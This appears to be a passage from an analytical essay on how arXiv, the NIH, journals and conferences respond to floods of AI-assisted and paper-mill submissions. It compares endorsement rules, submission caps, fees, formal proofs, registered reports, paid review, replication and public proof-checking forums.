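Singer (2025) is more hopeful, arguing in *Confronting the inevitable* that the machines that automate fraud can also automate its detection. One reason to agree is that a paper mill has to sell many papers, which gives investigators more to compare. Ten papers form 45 pairs that can be checked for shared images, authors or editors, while 1,000 papers form almost 500,000. A mill can easily vary its prose, but finding a new editor to bribe is much harder.

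An editor still has to act on what the software finds, which means contacting the authors, waiting for a reply, judging the evidence and often dealing with their university. About two-thirds of the papers in the duplicate-image network remain unretracted, so better detection would mostly add to the backlog unless journals also hired people to clear it. Screening before publication avoids much of this work, because an editor needs far less evidence to decline a paper than to retract one.

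### What this means for sincere amateurs

An amateur who believes in a theory leaves few of these traces. They have no stock of images, no paying co-authors and no friendly editor, and often only one paper. A screener built to catch paper mills would pass most of their papers, right or wrong, because it detects signs of deceit rather than mistakes in reasoning.

The evidence on invented references applies more directly to amateurs. On arXiv, last authors on papers with invented references had 62% fewer earlier publications than last authors on comparable papers, and on SSRN they had 73% fewer. Some are probably amateurs, but many will be students or young researchers.

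Sincere authors want to know about their mistakes, so an archive could show them any unmatched references before they submit and ask them to correct the errors. A paper mill could use the same list to avoid detection. Correcting the references would improve an amateur's paper, but it would also remove a warning sign without improving the theory.

Papers by amateurs and paper mills look most alike when they are formulaic. An amateur could ask a chatbot to find something in NHANES that correlates with depression and get a paper with real data, real references and good prose. A fraud detector would not flag the paper because it contains no fraud. But if the chatbot had tried 200 irrelevant factors, about ten would have looked significant by chance, and the author might never learn about the other 190.

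An honest amateur can easily test for chance findings by letting the chatbot search only the earlier survey years, then checking its findings in the later ones. Each chance finding would have about a 2.5% probability of being significant again in the same direction, so on average the ten would produce only one repeat in every four attempts. A link that is real but not causal would still pass this test.

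## Do limits on who may submit, and how much, protect reliability?

Rules about the submitter can turn papers away before anyone reads them, so such rules appeal to archives whose moderators can't keep up with submissions. arXiv introduced four new limits within a year.

### Surveys and position papers

Since 31 October 2025, anyone posting a survey or a position paper in arXiv's computer science section has had to prove that a journal or conference accepted it after peer review. According to The Decoder, arXiv said such papers used to be rare and good, but had become some of the easiest for AI "paper factories" to produce. 404 Media quotes arXiv as complaining that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies".

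The rule moves the checking from arXiv's moderators to conference and journal reviewers. Surveys make few new research claims, so readers probably lose little by waiting for them. But the rule is only as strict as the least selective venue arXiv recognises. An author can also get around it by adding a small experiment to a survey and calling it research. Nobody seems to have published a count of the papers the rule has kept out.

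### Endorsement by an established author

Until January 2026, a new arXiv submitter needed only an email address from a university or research institution. Singh points out that this had become a weak filter, because alumni and hospital staff can have such addresses and chatbots were advising newcomers to use one. Since 21 January, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field.

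Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish (Library Learning Space). He also said a large fraction of the fraudulent submissions were AI-generated.

An endorser must have several recent arXiv papers in the field. They should know the author or see the paper, but arXiv doesn't ask them to check that the work is correct. They should refuse to endorse an author who doesn't know the basic facts of the field.

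Suppose 1,000 people without research posts each want to submit a first paper, and 2% of the papers are right. If endorsers vouch for half of the people whose papers are right and 5% of the rest, 10 right and 49 wrong papers go through. Moderators then have 59 papers to look at instead of 1,000, and 17% of them are right instead of 2%, but the other 10 right papers never appear. These pass rates are invented, and the real ones depend heavily on whether amateurs with good results know anyone who can endorse them.

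A determined author can also ask many endorsers. If each has a 2% chance of agreeing, writing to 50 gives a 64% chance of at least one endorsement. arXiv discourages mass emails and can withdraw an endorser's rights, but each of the 50 still has to deal with the request.

The best evidence on the rule's effect is the count by Nee and colleagues, in which the number of highly productive mathematics authors with no recent record nearly tripled. Almost all of the 2026 period they counted came after the rule began, so endorsement clearly didn't stop these authors, though it may have stopped others. An author needs only one endorsement per field, so the rule doesn't limit how many papers they submit afterwards, and an author whose co-author submits the paper doesn't need one at all.

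### A year's ban for unchecked AI output

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what a language model wrote. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, include invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. He reasoned that readers can't trust anything in such a paper.

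Dietterich said that after their ban, authors would have to get each paper accepted at a peer-reviewed venue before posting it. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can ask for reinstatement after the one-year ban, and arXiv requires peer-reviewed work only in some cases, typically for three papers. Software flags suspect submissions, and readers can report papers that got through. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, but it would leave a collaboration of thousands to identify who was at fault.

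Unlike arXiv's other rules, the ban responds to something the author did in the paper. Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud, told Times Higher Education that the ban was aimed mainly at paper mills. It probably catches careless authors more often than mills, since most of the arXiv papers with unmatched references have only a few.

Reese Richardson, whose team traced the paper-mill networks, doubted that arXiv could enforce the rule. Thousands of manuscripts a year would qualify for punishment, and staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. If arXiv punished only a few, he argued, the others would have little reason to change.

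Sigurðsson may be too pessimistic about ordinary authors. If only 2% of offenders are caught, the expected penalty is about a week without access to arXiv, which is still worse than spending an hour looking up references. The threat means much less to someone who can submit under another name. He also says that detection tools don't stay useful for long, because AI models change and users react to arXiv's measures.

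arXiv hasn't reported how many authors it has banned or whether invented references have become rarer. Even a perfectly enforced ban would test only whether an author had checked the references and removed the chatbot's remarks. A paper whose central argument is wrong would pass.

### Two submissions a month

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. According to a summary by the mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026), the cap covers all subjects together and counts rejected papers, but not papers that a co-author submits. A limit of three active submissions at a time had been in place since 2024.

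Boboris explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators restricted the few people who went well above it. She calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), Dietterich said that a small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. This could delay other people's papers for days or weeks.

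Submissions rose anyway:

| Month | Submissions | New rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 26,000 | None of the four |
| March 2026 | Over 30,000 | Surveys, endorsement |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | Surveys, endorsement, ban |
| October 2026 | 42,152 | All four |

October's total, reported by Times Higher Education, was 4% above September's, but October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Over the previous year, the daily rate had grown by an average of 3.7% a month. If that trend had continued, October would have had about 43,300 submissions, roughly 1,100 more than arrived. The cap may explain the gap, but monthly totals can easily vary by that much for other reasons.

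### Why a cap may not lower the total

Most submitters never reach the cap. An author could have posted 16 mathematics papers between January and August without exceeding two a month, and Nee and colleagues counted anyone with five as highly productive. The table shows a hypothetical month with 30,000 submitters.

| Papers each person wants to send | People | Papers without the cap | Papers with the cap |
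|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| 2 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 8 | 500 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 30,000 | 40,000 | 36,000 |

Here the cap cuts submissions by 10%. If underlying demand kept growing by 3.7% a month, the total would be back at 40,000 in three months. Some blocked papers would also return the following month.

Co-authors can also take turns submitting. The astrophysicist who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this, and a team of four could submit eight papers a month. Avasthi (2026) points out in *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To* that a paper mill can rotate submitters just as easily. She says the cap will affect, among others, a laboratory finishing three papers after two years of work and a student posting thesis chapters.

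The laboratory can probably get around the cap by having different members submit, but the student can't if they are the only author, nor can an amateur who works alone. The cap therefore restricts people without co-authors the most, whatever the quality of their work.

Avasthi also objects that the cap applies to every category, although the growth was concentrated in artificial intelligence, where submissions rose more than sixfold in two years. (Gault gives the sixfold figure for all of computer science, but this can't be right. Computer science was already more than a third of arXiv in 2024, so six times as many papers would exceed September's total for the whole site.) She argues that counting rejected papers toward the cap will make authors hold back anything a moderator might dislike. arXiv would see some of this as a benefit, because it wants authors to send only their strongest work.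 But authors with unusual papers are the most likely to hold back, and some of those papers will be right.

The total is also a poor measure of whether the cap works, because arXiv adopted the cap to share out moderators' time. In the invented month, if each of the 4,000 blocked papers would have taken three times as long to moderate as each of the others, blocking them would free a quarter of the moderators' time. arXiv could show whether the cap is freeing time by publishing papers' waiting times and moderators' hours from before and after October.

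The cap probably has little effect on reliability. If only 2% of the blocked papers were right, compared with 10% of the rest, blocking them would raise the share of papers that are right from 9.2% to 10%. If readers then used a filter that passes 80% of right papers and 5% of wrong ones, the share of passed papers that are right would rise from 62% to 64%. The cap would help more if moderators used the time they saved to read the remaining papers more carefully.

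### Six grant applications a year

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, adopted a similar limit before arXiv did. Since 25 September 2025 it has accepted at most six applications per calendar year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. It set the limit after finding investigators submitting more than 40 applications in a single round, some of which may have been written with AI. It also stopped considering applications that AI had substantially developed.

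The NIH counts an application against the limit of every principal investigator named on it, so colleagues who lead projects together can't avoid the limit by taking turns submitting, as arXiv's co-authors can. If arXiv did the same, one prolific senior author could use up the allowance of every student they write with.

The NIH acknowledged that relatively few investigators send more than six applications a year, so its limit of six doesn't affect most applicants, but an investigator who wanted to send 40 can no longer send 34 of them. The limit is also weak evidence about amateurs, because the NIH funds institutions and rarely individuals.

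### Reviewing in exchange for submitting

Some conferences ask authors to help review submissions. ICLR, for example, has required anyone with three or more submissions to review at least six papers. If each paper needs three reviews, three submissions need nine, so one author's six reviews cover two-thirds of the work and the co-authors can cover the rest.

Requiring authors to review in proportion to what they submit makes checking capacity grow with submissions, so verification pressure needn't rise, as with Galaxy Zoo's votes.

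But a compulsory reviewer may do the job badly. About a fifth of the reviews for ICLR 2026 seem to have been AI-generated, although nobody has shown that the duty to review caused this. CVPR, a computer vision conference, tried to enforce quality in 2025 by rejecting 19 papers whose authors had been highly irresponsible reviewers. That gives authors a reason to review carefully, but it also removes papers for reasons unrelated to whether their claims are right.

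Requiring submitters to review other papers suits amateurs worst, because someone who can't tell whether their own proof is right can't usefully judge another person's. A conference that exempted amateurs would again be reviewing their papers without getting reviews in return, which is manageable only while few amateurs submit.

### The economic case for fees

A submission fee could keep weak papers out without using any reviewer time. In Achim's model, an editor who charges no fee has to deter weak authors by asking for more ambitious papers, which take longer to review.

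Suppose getting onto the ambitious track is worth 3 units to a weak author and 5 to a strong one, and AI has cut the extra effort it takes to 2 units for both. The weak author then gains 1 unit by choosing that track, and the strong author gains 3. If ambitious papers carry a fee of 2 units, the weak author loses 1 unit by choosing the track, while the strong author still gains 1. The editor can then give strong work the scrutiny it deserves without attracting weak authors to the ambitious track.

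Achim proves a version of this for a model with only two types of researcher. If production costs are low enough, fees that depend on a paper's ambition can restore the outcome the editor would choose if quality were visible. He also considers a competitive market in which researchers pay for the reviewer time they use. In that market, cheaper production increases the total benefit from research after subtracting the costs of producing and checking it.

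Bergstrom and Gross's model suggests a similar role for fees, although they use it to argue a different point. If AI halves the cost of submitting, the minimum chance of acceptance that makes a submission worthwhile also halves, for example from 20% to 10%. A fee equal to the saving would bring it back to 20%.

Achim cites several other models that examine fees or alternatives to them:

| Model | Result or subject |
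|---|---|
| Cotton (2013) | Fees and editorial delays both discourage authors with poor prospects, which saves referees' time |
| Lopez-Lira and Seyfi (2026) | Fees can prevent the losses from an AI-driven surge if they are set at the best level |
| Atasu (2026) | AI-assisted papers congest reviewing, and editors can respond with fees, pay for reviewers or separate tracks |
| Lawford (2026) and Fourie (2026) | Quotas and prices for submissions when manuscripts are cheap to write |
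| Liu and Tan (2026) | More precise reviewing can interrupt the cycle in which noisy reviews attract more submissions |
| Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026) | Strong authors can still distinguish themselves when AI does the work, but they have to signal more |

The last two don't rely on fees, so together the models don't settle whether a fee is the best remedy. The others mostly support charging a fee under the right conditions, and setting the fee correctly is the hardest of these to meet in practice.

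One clear advantage of a fee over a cap is that someone with three good papers in a month can pay to submit the third, while arXiv makes them wait. The main weakness is that Achim's researchers know how good their own projects are, but a sincere amateur whom a chatbot has spent three weeks persuading does not. That amateur will gladly pay $100 to submit a theory they believe will make them famous. Fees should work better on people who know their papers are weak, such as those padding a CV, if the fee exceeds what they gain from a publication. A paper mill, though, can add the fee to its price.

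The burden of a fee also depends on the author's wealth. A professor can often pay $100 from a grant, but an amateur or a researcher in a poor country may have to pay it personally. For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference IJCAI set a fee of $100 per paper but waived it if none of the paper's authors was on another submission. This charges people who submit several papers and lets a newcomer submit one for free, but it wouldn't slow a surge of people who each submit one paper.

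### What would happen to someone like Price?

Outsiders object that most of these rules depend on who someone is or how much they send, so they can stop good amateurs along with bad ones. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes asking arXiv for an accommodation after disclosing a disability, and being told "we cannot make exceptions". This is one side's account. Still, the endorsement requirement is harder on people who don't already know researchers.

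arXiv's defence is that it exists for the scientific community, and that anyone it turns away can publish on their own website or submit to a journal. An amateur can do both. But a personal website gets few readers, and a journal editor may reject the paper without review.

Liam Price, the amateur whose chatbot proved Erdős problem 1196, had a correct proof but couldn't judge it. The table compares someone in his position with an amateur who has a wrong 200-page proof that nobody has read. It assumes each wants to post one mathematics paper, or submit it to a conference that has the rule in question.

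| Rule | Correct proof | Wrong proof |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review for surveys | No effect | No effect |
| Endorsement | Needs a willing expert | Needs a willing expert |
| One-year ban | Safe if the references are real and no chatbot remarks remain | The same |
| Two papers a month | No effect | No effect |
| $100 fee | Pays if confident | Pays if confident |
| Duty to review | Can't review well | Can't review well |

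Only endorsement gives anyone a chance to tell the two apart, and only if the endorser looks at the mathematics, which arXiv doesn't require. Price might have found an endorser. His friend Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, may not have had enough recent papers to endorse anyone, but the experts Barreto alerted could have. Someone with the same proof and no such friend might have written to dozens of strangers without getting a reply.

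The ban could also have hurt him. The chatbot's raw output was poorly written, and a person who can't follow a proof may also miss an invented reference in it. If he had posted the output unedited and it had contained an invented reference, he could have lost access for a year even though he was right.

The cap would start to matter if he submitted regularly. An amateur who gave a good model many Erdős problems might have five correct proofs in a month. They could submit only two, and a rejected paper would count toward the cap. Combining short proofs into one paper would avoid the problem, and would probably be easier for moderators too.

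The independent researcher proposes that arXiv provisionally accept papers from people without endorsers and have its own reviewers look at them. Without a limit, this would recreate the workload that endorsement was meant to reduce. arXiv could instead draw 50 such papers a month by lottery and ask specialists to grade them. Each amateur would have some chance of being read without knowing anyone, and the workload would stay the same however many applied.

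The lottery would also provide the missing estimate of how often amateurs are right. If 12 of the 600 papers drawn in a year were correct, the true share among all the papers entered would probably be between about 1% and 3.5%. arXiv could then estimate how many correct papers its endorsement rule keeps out, and decide whether the rule saves moderators enough time to justify keeping those papers out.

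## Do proof requirements and paid checking work better?

arXiv's cap and endorsement rules turn papers away without anyone examining the claim. Journals and archives could instead make authors supply evidence that takes little work to check, or they could pay for more checking. Either would take more effort to run than a cap, but could separate a right claim from a wrong one by an equally unknown author.

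### Shifting work from readers to authors

Authors usually know which evidence each of their claims depends on, but each reviewer has to work this out again from the prose. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that authors should record these links once, so that every later reader has less to do.

Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" alongside the paper, a file that lists the claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, and records which of them support or contradict which. A reviewer could pick one claim, look only at what supports it, and attach an objection to that claim. Software would flag obvious gaps, such as a claim marked as supported with no evidence attached.

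The blueprint idea comes from a tool that splits a long Lean proof into small statements. Mathematicians used it to formalise the proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, with help from non-experts. Each contributor could work on one statement, and Lean checked the result. Ma acknowledges that other fields have no such automatic check, so a blueprint there can only make an argument easier to inspect.

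If a blueprint takes the author five hours and shortens each of three reviews from two hours to an hour and a half, the total work rises by three and a half hours. But the reviewers spend a quarter less time, and journals are short of reviewers' time. Nobody has measured whether blueprints save that much. Ma calls the benefit a hypothesis and suggests comparing how many errors reviewers find with and without a blueprint.

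A chatbot can also write a plausible blueprint for a bad paper. Ma replies that a reviewer can more easily challenge a specific link than a vague paragraph. However, in an experiment at the 2024 NeurIPS conference described by You and colleagues, an AI assistant helped authors comply with the submission checklist, but authors could game it with invented justifications. Requirements are harder to game when authors have to supply something a computer can run.

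### Formal proofs

A formal proof is the strongest evidence of this kind. OpenAI helped formalise the proofs of its ten August results and took responsibility for their correctness. A rule requiring a complete Lean proof would have held back most of the October release and caught the sign error that led to three withdrawals.

Such a rule would lose some right claims, because many results are hard to formalise. Suppose 10,000 claims arrive and 2% are right. If authors can formalise 30% of the right ones, and 0.1% of the wrong ones get through because the formal statement is faulty, 60 right and 10 wrong claims pass. About 86% of the accepted claims are then right. The ordinary filter in the earlier example let through 160 right claims, but only 25% of the claims it accepted were right. These pass rates are invented. An author who fails can return with a better proof, and the delay does not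 harm readers.

The rule would help an unknown author who has a proof of a listed problem, because they wouldn't need an endorser. It would help less when amateurs write their own formal statements, because an expert would still have to read those. A formal proof also doesn't settle who deserves credit, as the dispute over the August results showed.

### Runnable code and raw data

Some economics and political science journals already require authors to share their code and data. In *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (2024), Brodeur and colleagues re-examined 110 papers from leading journals in those fields. They could reproduce more than 85% of the results, but found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers. When they tried other reasonable analyses, about 70% of the significant results remained significant. Reviewers would have struggled to find these problems by reading the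 papers alone.

Raw data can also expose fabrication. John Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 clinical trials submitted to it. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2021), he reports finding false data in 44% of the 153 trials for which he had a spreadsheet of individual patients, and in 2% of the other 373. The journal asked for data more often when it had reason for concern, so the two groups weren't alike, but the gap still suggests that he would have missed most of the false data if he had seen only the manuscripts.

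A careful fraudster can invent a convincing spreadsheet, and AI makes that easier. Shared code also doesn't reveal the analyses that an author ran and left out.

### Plans registered before the data

Registered reports are meant to deal with those hidden analyses. The author submits the question, method and planned analysis before collecting data, and reviewers assess the plan. If they approve it, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the result, provided the author follows the plan. The author then has no reason to hide a negative result or to keep analysing until something looks significant.

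*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers and recorded whether each paper's first hypothesis was supported.

| | Papers | First hypothesis supported |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary papers | 152 | 96% |
| Registered reports | 71 | 44% |
| Registered reports of original studies | 30 | 50% |
| Registered reports of replications | 41 | 39% |

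The 96% figure can't hold for everything psychologists test. If a typical study had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only about 80% of results would be positive even if every hypothesis were true. Researchers must therefore be leaving many negative results out of ordinary papers, or reaching positive ones through flexible analysis.

The study measured how often authors report success. Nobody replicated both sets of papers to see how often they are right, so the comparison doesn't show that half of the ordinary papers are wrong. Researchers may also choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, or when they expect a negative result that would otherwise be hard to publish. More than half of the registered reports were replications, which often target doubtful findings, but the gap is still large among original studies alone.

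Large heart and lung trials funded by the US government show a similar pattern. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, found that 17 of 30 trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 later ones. Around 2000, researchers began registering their main outcome in advance. Treatments and trial methods also changed over this period, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

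Registration works when the data don't exist yet. If they do, an author can download a public health survey, find a correlation and then "register" a plan to look for it. A journal could prevent this by approving plans only for the next release of the survey. Registered reports make the claims that pass more reliable, but they don't save reviewers time, because reviewers read the plan and later check the finished paper. A journal that received many more of them would still need more reviewers.

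Amateurs can post a plan online for free, and some could do a simple study. A chatbot can help them write the plan, which is safer than asking it to search for a finding. But few amateurs can recruit hundreds of participants, and almost none can run a drug trial.

### Paying reviewers

Journals could also pay for more checking. *Critical Care Medicine* tested this by offering reviewers $250 during some two-week periods and nothing during others. *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (Cotton, Alam and colleagues, 2025) reports the results and calls the trial quasi-randomised because the date determined who got the offer.

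| | Offered $250 | Offered nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 414 | 301 |
| Accepted | 53% | 48% |
| Completed a review | 50% | 42% |
| Typical time to complete | 11 days | 12 days |

The difference in acceptances could easily be due to chance. The difference in completed reviews is just large enough to be statistically significant, and the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to 15 percentage points. Editors rated the paid and unpaid reviews about equally good.

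For every 100 invitations, payment produced about eight extra reviews. But the journal would also have to pay the 42 people who would have reviewed for free, so the total would be about $12,500, or more than $1,600 per extra review. An editor could get the same eight reviews by sending about 18 more unpaid invitations, though this works less well when every journal is inviting the same people. The trial can't show whether paid reviewers did more reviewing overall or only turned down other journals.

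Paying every reviewer would be expensive but possible for publishers. Three reviews at $250 each come to $750 a paper, well below the £4,000 that Heesen and Bright cite for publishing an article. Paying reviewers would be far beyond a free archive's means. Three paid reviews of every paper that arXiv received in September 2026 would have cost about $30 million.

A flat fee also rewards someone who pastes in a chatbot's review. ERROR, a programme at the University of Bern, instead chooses influential published papers, pays a specialist to examine each one, and adds a bonus that depends on how serious the errors are. curl's cash rewards attracted made-up reports because anyone could send one. ERROR avoids this because its staff choose the reviewers, but amateurs can't take part unless invited, and only a few papers get checked.

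Ma objects that extra reviewers don't make any paper easier to check. If submissions double every two years, as they recently did at arXiv, a journal that pays for checking has to double its budget just as often.

### Replication and AI reanalysis

Replication tests the claim itself, but few teams can afford to do it often. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington et al., 2021) reports that the team finished 50, from 23 papers. Missing details, uncooperative authors and unexpected laboratory problems stopped many of the others. For the positive effects the team could compare, the median effect size was 85% smaller in the replications than in the originals.

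Funders won't pay to replicate every paper, but they could replicate a random sample. With 200 replications a year and a success rate of about 55%, the estimate of a field's true replication rate would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. Readers could then see whether reliability was falling as submissions grew. A sample this small would do little to deter bad papers, because each author's chance of selection would be tiny.

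AI could rerun far more studies when the code and data are public. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility in Quantitative Social Science* (Brodeur et al., 2025), an early test, found that teams of researchers reproduced published findings much more often and caught more major errors than teams that left most of the work to ChatGPT. This result probably understates what AI can do now, because the models tested are badly out of date and today's agents routinely finish software tasks that take a person a day.

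An AI reanalysis can test whether a finding holds under other reasonable analysis choices, such as different control variables. It can't show whether the original data were real or whether a new sample would give the same result. Amateurs without a laboratory could also rerun a published analysis and report a specific coding error, which the original researchers could confirm in minutes. This would help more research get checked, much as Foldit players helped by correcting published protein structures.

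Reanalysts can also choose which results to report. Someone who wants to discredit a paper could have an agent try 500 alternative analyses, then report only the 20 that don't support its finding. A journal should therefore ask reanalysts to fix their list of alternatives in advance or to publish every run.

### The $5 million pledge to mathematicians

In October 2026, news sites reported that OpenAI would pay mathematicians $5 million to examine AI-made mathematics. On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a private funder of science, confirmed the programme, describing it as a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with the rise of AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that the $15 million will be a mix of money and resources from OpenAI, Anthropic and the foundation, with $5 million coming from OpenAI.

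The foundation will choose among proposals for workshops, conferences and other activities. OpenAI therefore isn't offering a fee for each manuscript, and nobody has promised to read them all.

Dividing $5 million among the 719 manuscripts left after the withdrawals gives about $6,950 each. theHigherGeometer (2026) put it at about $7,000 and guessed that this would buy seven or so days of an expert consultant's time. At $100 an hour, it would buy about 70 hours, nearly six times what the First Proof referees spent on each short solution. If readers checked only the 216 or so groups of results without a complete formal proof, they would have about $23,000 for each.

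That looks like enough for one careful reading if all the money went to readers, but some of it will go elsewhere. Finding the readers would be harder. Seventy hours for each manuscript is about 50,000 hours in total, or 25 years of full-time work for one person. Perhaps only a few dozen people in the world can quickly judge some of these papers, and the time they spend on them is taken from reviewing other people's work.

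OpenAI gave a figure of just under $2,000 for its August results. Willison (2026) reads this as the cost of each result, while others took it as the total for all ten. Even at the higher cost, the money pledged for reading would still be more than three times the cost of producing a result.

It makes sense for a company that releases hundreds of claims at once to pay for checking them. Letting a foundation award the money also reduces the risk that readers go easy on their sponsor. But the arrangement depends on goodwill and lets the company decide how much work to create. The Association for Human Mathematics objected that "mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", according to Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026). An amateur with one unread proof also has no comparable budget to pay for checking.

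Funding might achieve more if it reduced the work needed for later checks. Renaissance Philanthropy runs the Mathlib Initiative, which hires professional reviewers for Lean's main library because volunteers couldn't keep up with its growth. With a fuller library, authors would have fewer definitions to write and experts would have fewer to read.

### ProofForum

Some mathematicians want to check AI-made proofs in public instead. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026), a mathematician at the University of Naples, describes a website he built with friends and colleagues where anyone can examine such proofs. He wants it to work like GitHub, where programmers post code and correct each other's work.

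People could point out a gap, repair it, notice that a result is already known, shorten an argument or explain its main idea. Eventually some would certify that the proof seems correct. Trombetti expects confidence in a result to build gradually through these contributions. The site would record who did what, because he thinks the person who prompted the AI, the person who verified the proof and the person who made it understandable deserve different kinds of credit. A record of failed attempts could also stop several people from paying for the same search.

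Doing quick checks first would save a lot of time. Suppose people post 100 proofs, 10 of them right, and a full reading takes 12 hours. Reading everything would take 1,200 hours. If someone first spends half an hour on each proof, looking for an earlier solution or an obvious gap, and this removes 60 wrong ones, the total falls to 530 hours. Amateurs could do some of these checks, such as searching the literature or testing small cases with a program.

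Lean could do part of the checking, and Trombetti welcomes this. But like DeMillo and Lipton, he wants proofs that people can learn from, and he considers it a real contribution to turn fifty pages of AI output into a clear five-page argument.

The difficulty is finding people to read the proofs. Trombetti has posted AI-made papers that claim to solve problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known list of open questions in group theory. He says he hasn't checked every detail and regards this as part of the experiment. If most users do the same, the site will fill with proofs that nobody has read, like the 200-page papers Bloom described. A forum could limit this by asking each person to check one proof for every one they post, though the least experienced users would do that badly.

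Nobody has published figures on how many ProofForum papers have had a careful reader. The closest evidence comes from the Erdős problems site, where a user caught Barreto and Price's mistake within hours. But specialists already cared about the problems listed there, and well-known mathematicians read the comments.

OpenAI has tried a more organised version. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October, calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for three major results. The shepherds organise groups to understand the results and advise on how to release each one. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* had announced that an independent group would guide the review of such results. Experts will do this work for a famous problem, but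 are unlikely to do it for an amateur's theorem.

### The filters compared

| Filter | What it checks | Who pays | How people can game it | Effect on outsiders | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Whether the proof establishes the formal statement | Author | Prove an easier statement | Good if experts have written the statement | Strong on validity, none on importance |
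| Code and data | Whether the calculations hold up, and sometimes whether the data are real | Author, plus whoever reruns them | Invent data, or hide failed analyses | Mostly neutral | Moderate |
| Registered report | Whether the method is sound and the author kept to it | Author and volunteer reviewers | Look at existing data first | Open, but new data are expensive | Moderate: a large difference, but authors chose the format |
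| Blueprint | Whether each claim has stated support | Author | Have a chatbot fill it in | Open to anyone | None yet, only a prototype |
| Paid review | Whatever the reviewer examines | Journal or funder | Paste in an AI review | Helps only if an editor sends the paper out | One trial: slightly more reviews, no better |
| Replication | Whether the finding appears again | Funder | Pick easy targets | Outsiders rarely get chosen | Strong for the claims tested |
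| AI reanalysis | Whether the finding survives other analyses | Anyone, at low cost | Report only the failures | Lets amateurs check professionals | Weak and out of date |
| Pledge to mathematicians | Whether selected AI results are right and useful | AI companies and a foundation | Fund friendly or easy projects | Little direct benefit | No results yet |
| ProofForum | Errors, novelty and clarity | Volunteers | Post in bulk, or certify friends' proofs | Open to anyone | No counts yet |

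Formal proofs suit mathematics and theoretical computer science best, and a forum like ProofForum could handle the questions that Lean proofs don't settle. Archives shouldn't require formal proofs in every branch of mathematics yet, because some branches still lack the basic formal definitions. Archives could instead give formally proved papers a faster route through moderation and keep the ordinary route open.

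Code and data requirements work best in economics, machine learning and other fields where claims come from computation. Registered reports suit psychology, where new data are fairly cheap to collect, and medicine, where trials already need a plan before they start. For medical claims, editors should also ask for individual patients' data, since registration alone wouldn't have stopped the trials that Carlisle caught.

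Laboratory biology and chemistry depend more on replication, so funders would do best to pay for replicating claims that other researchers are about to build on. Sharing raw measurements would also help, as it did when chemists re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray data.

None of these filters works well on a general theory of physics written with a chatbot. A blueprint might help a little, because an author who has to list the evidence for each claim may notice that there isn't any. An archive could also require one numerical prediction that differs from the accepted theory's. A moderator could see in a minute whether the author had supplied one, but a physicist would still have to check that it follows from the author's theory.
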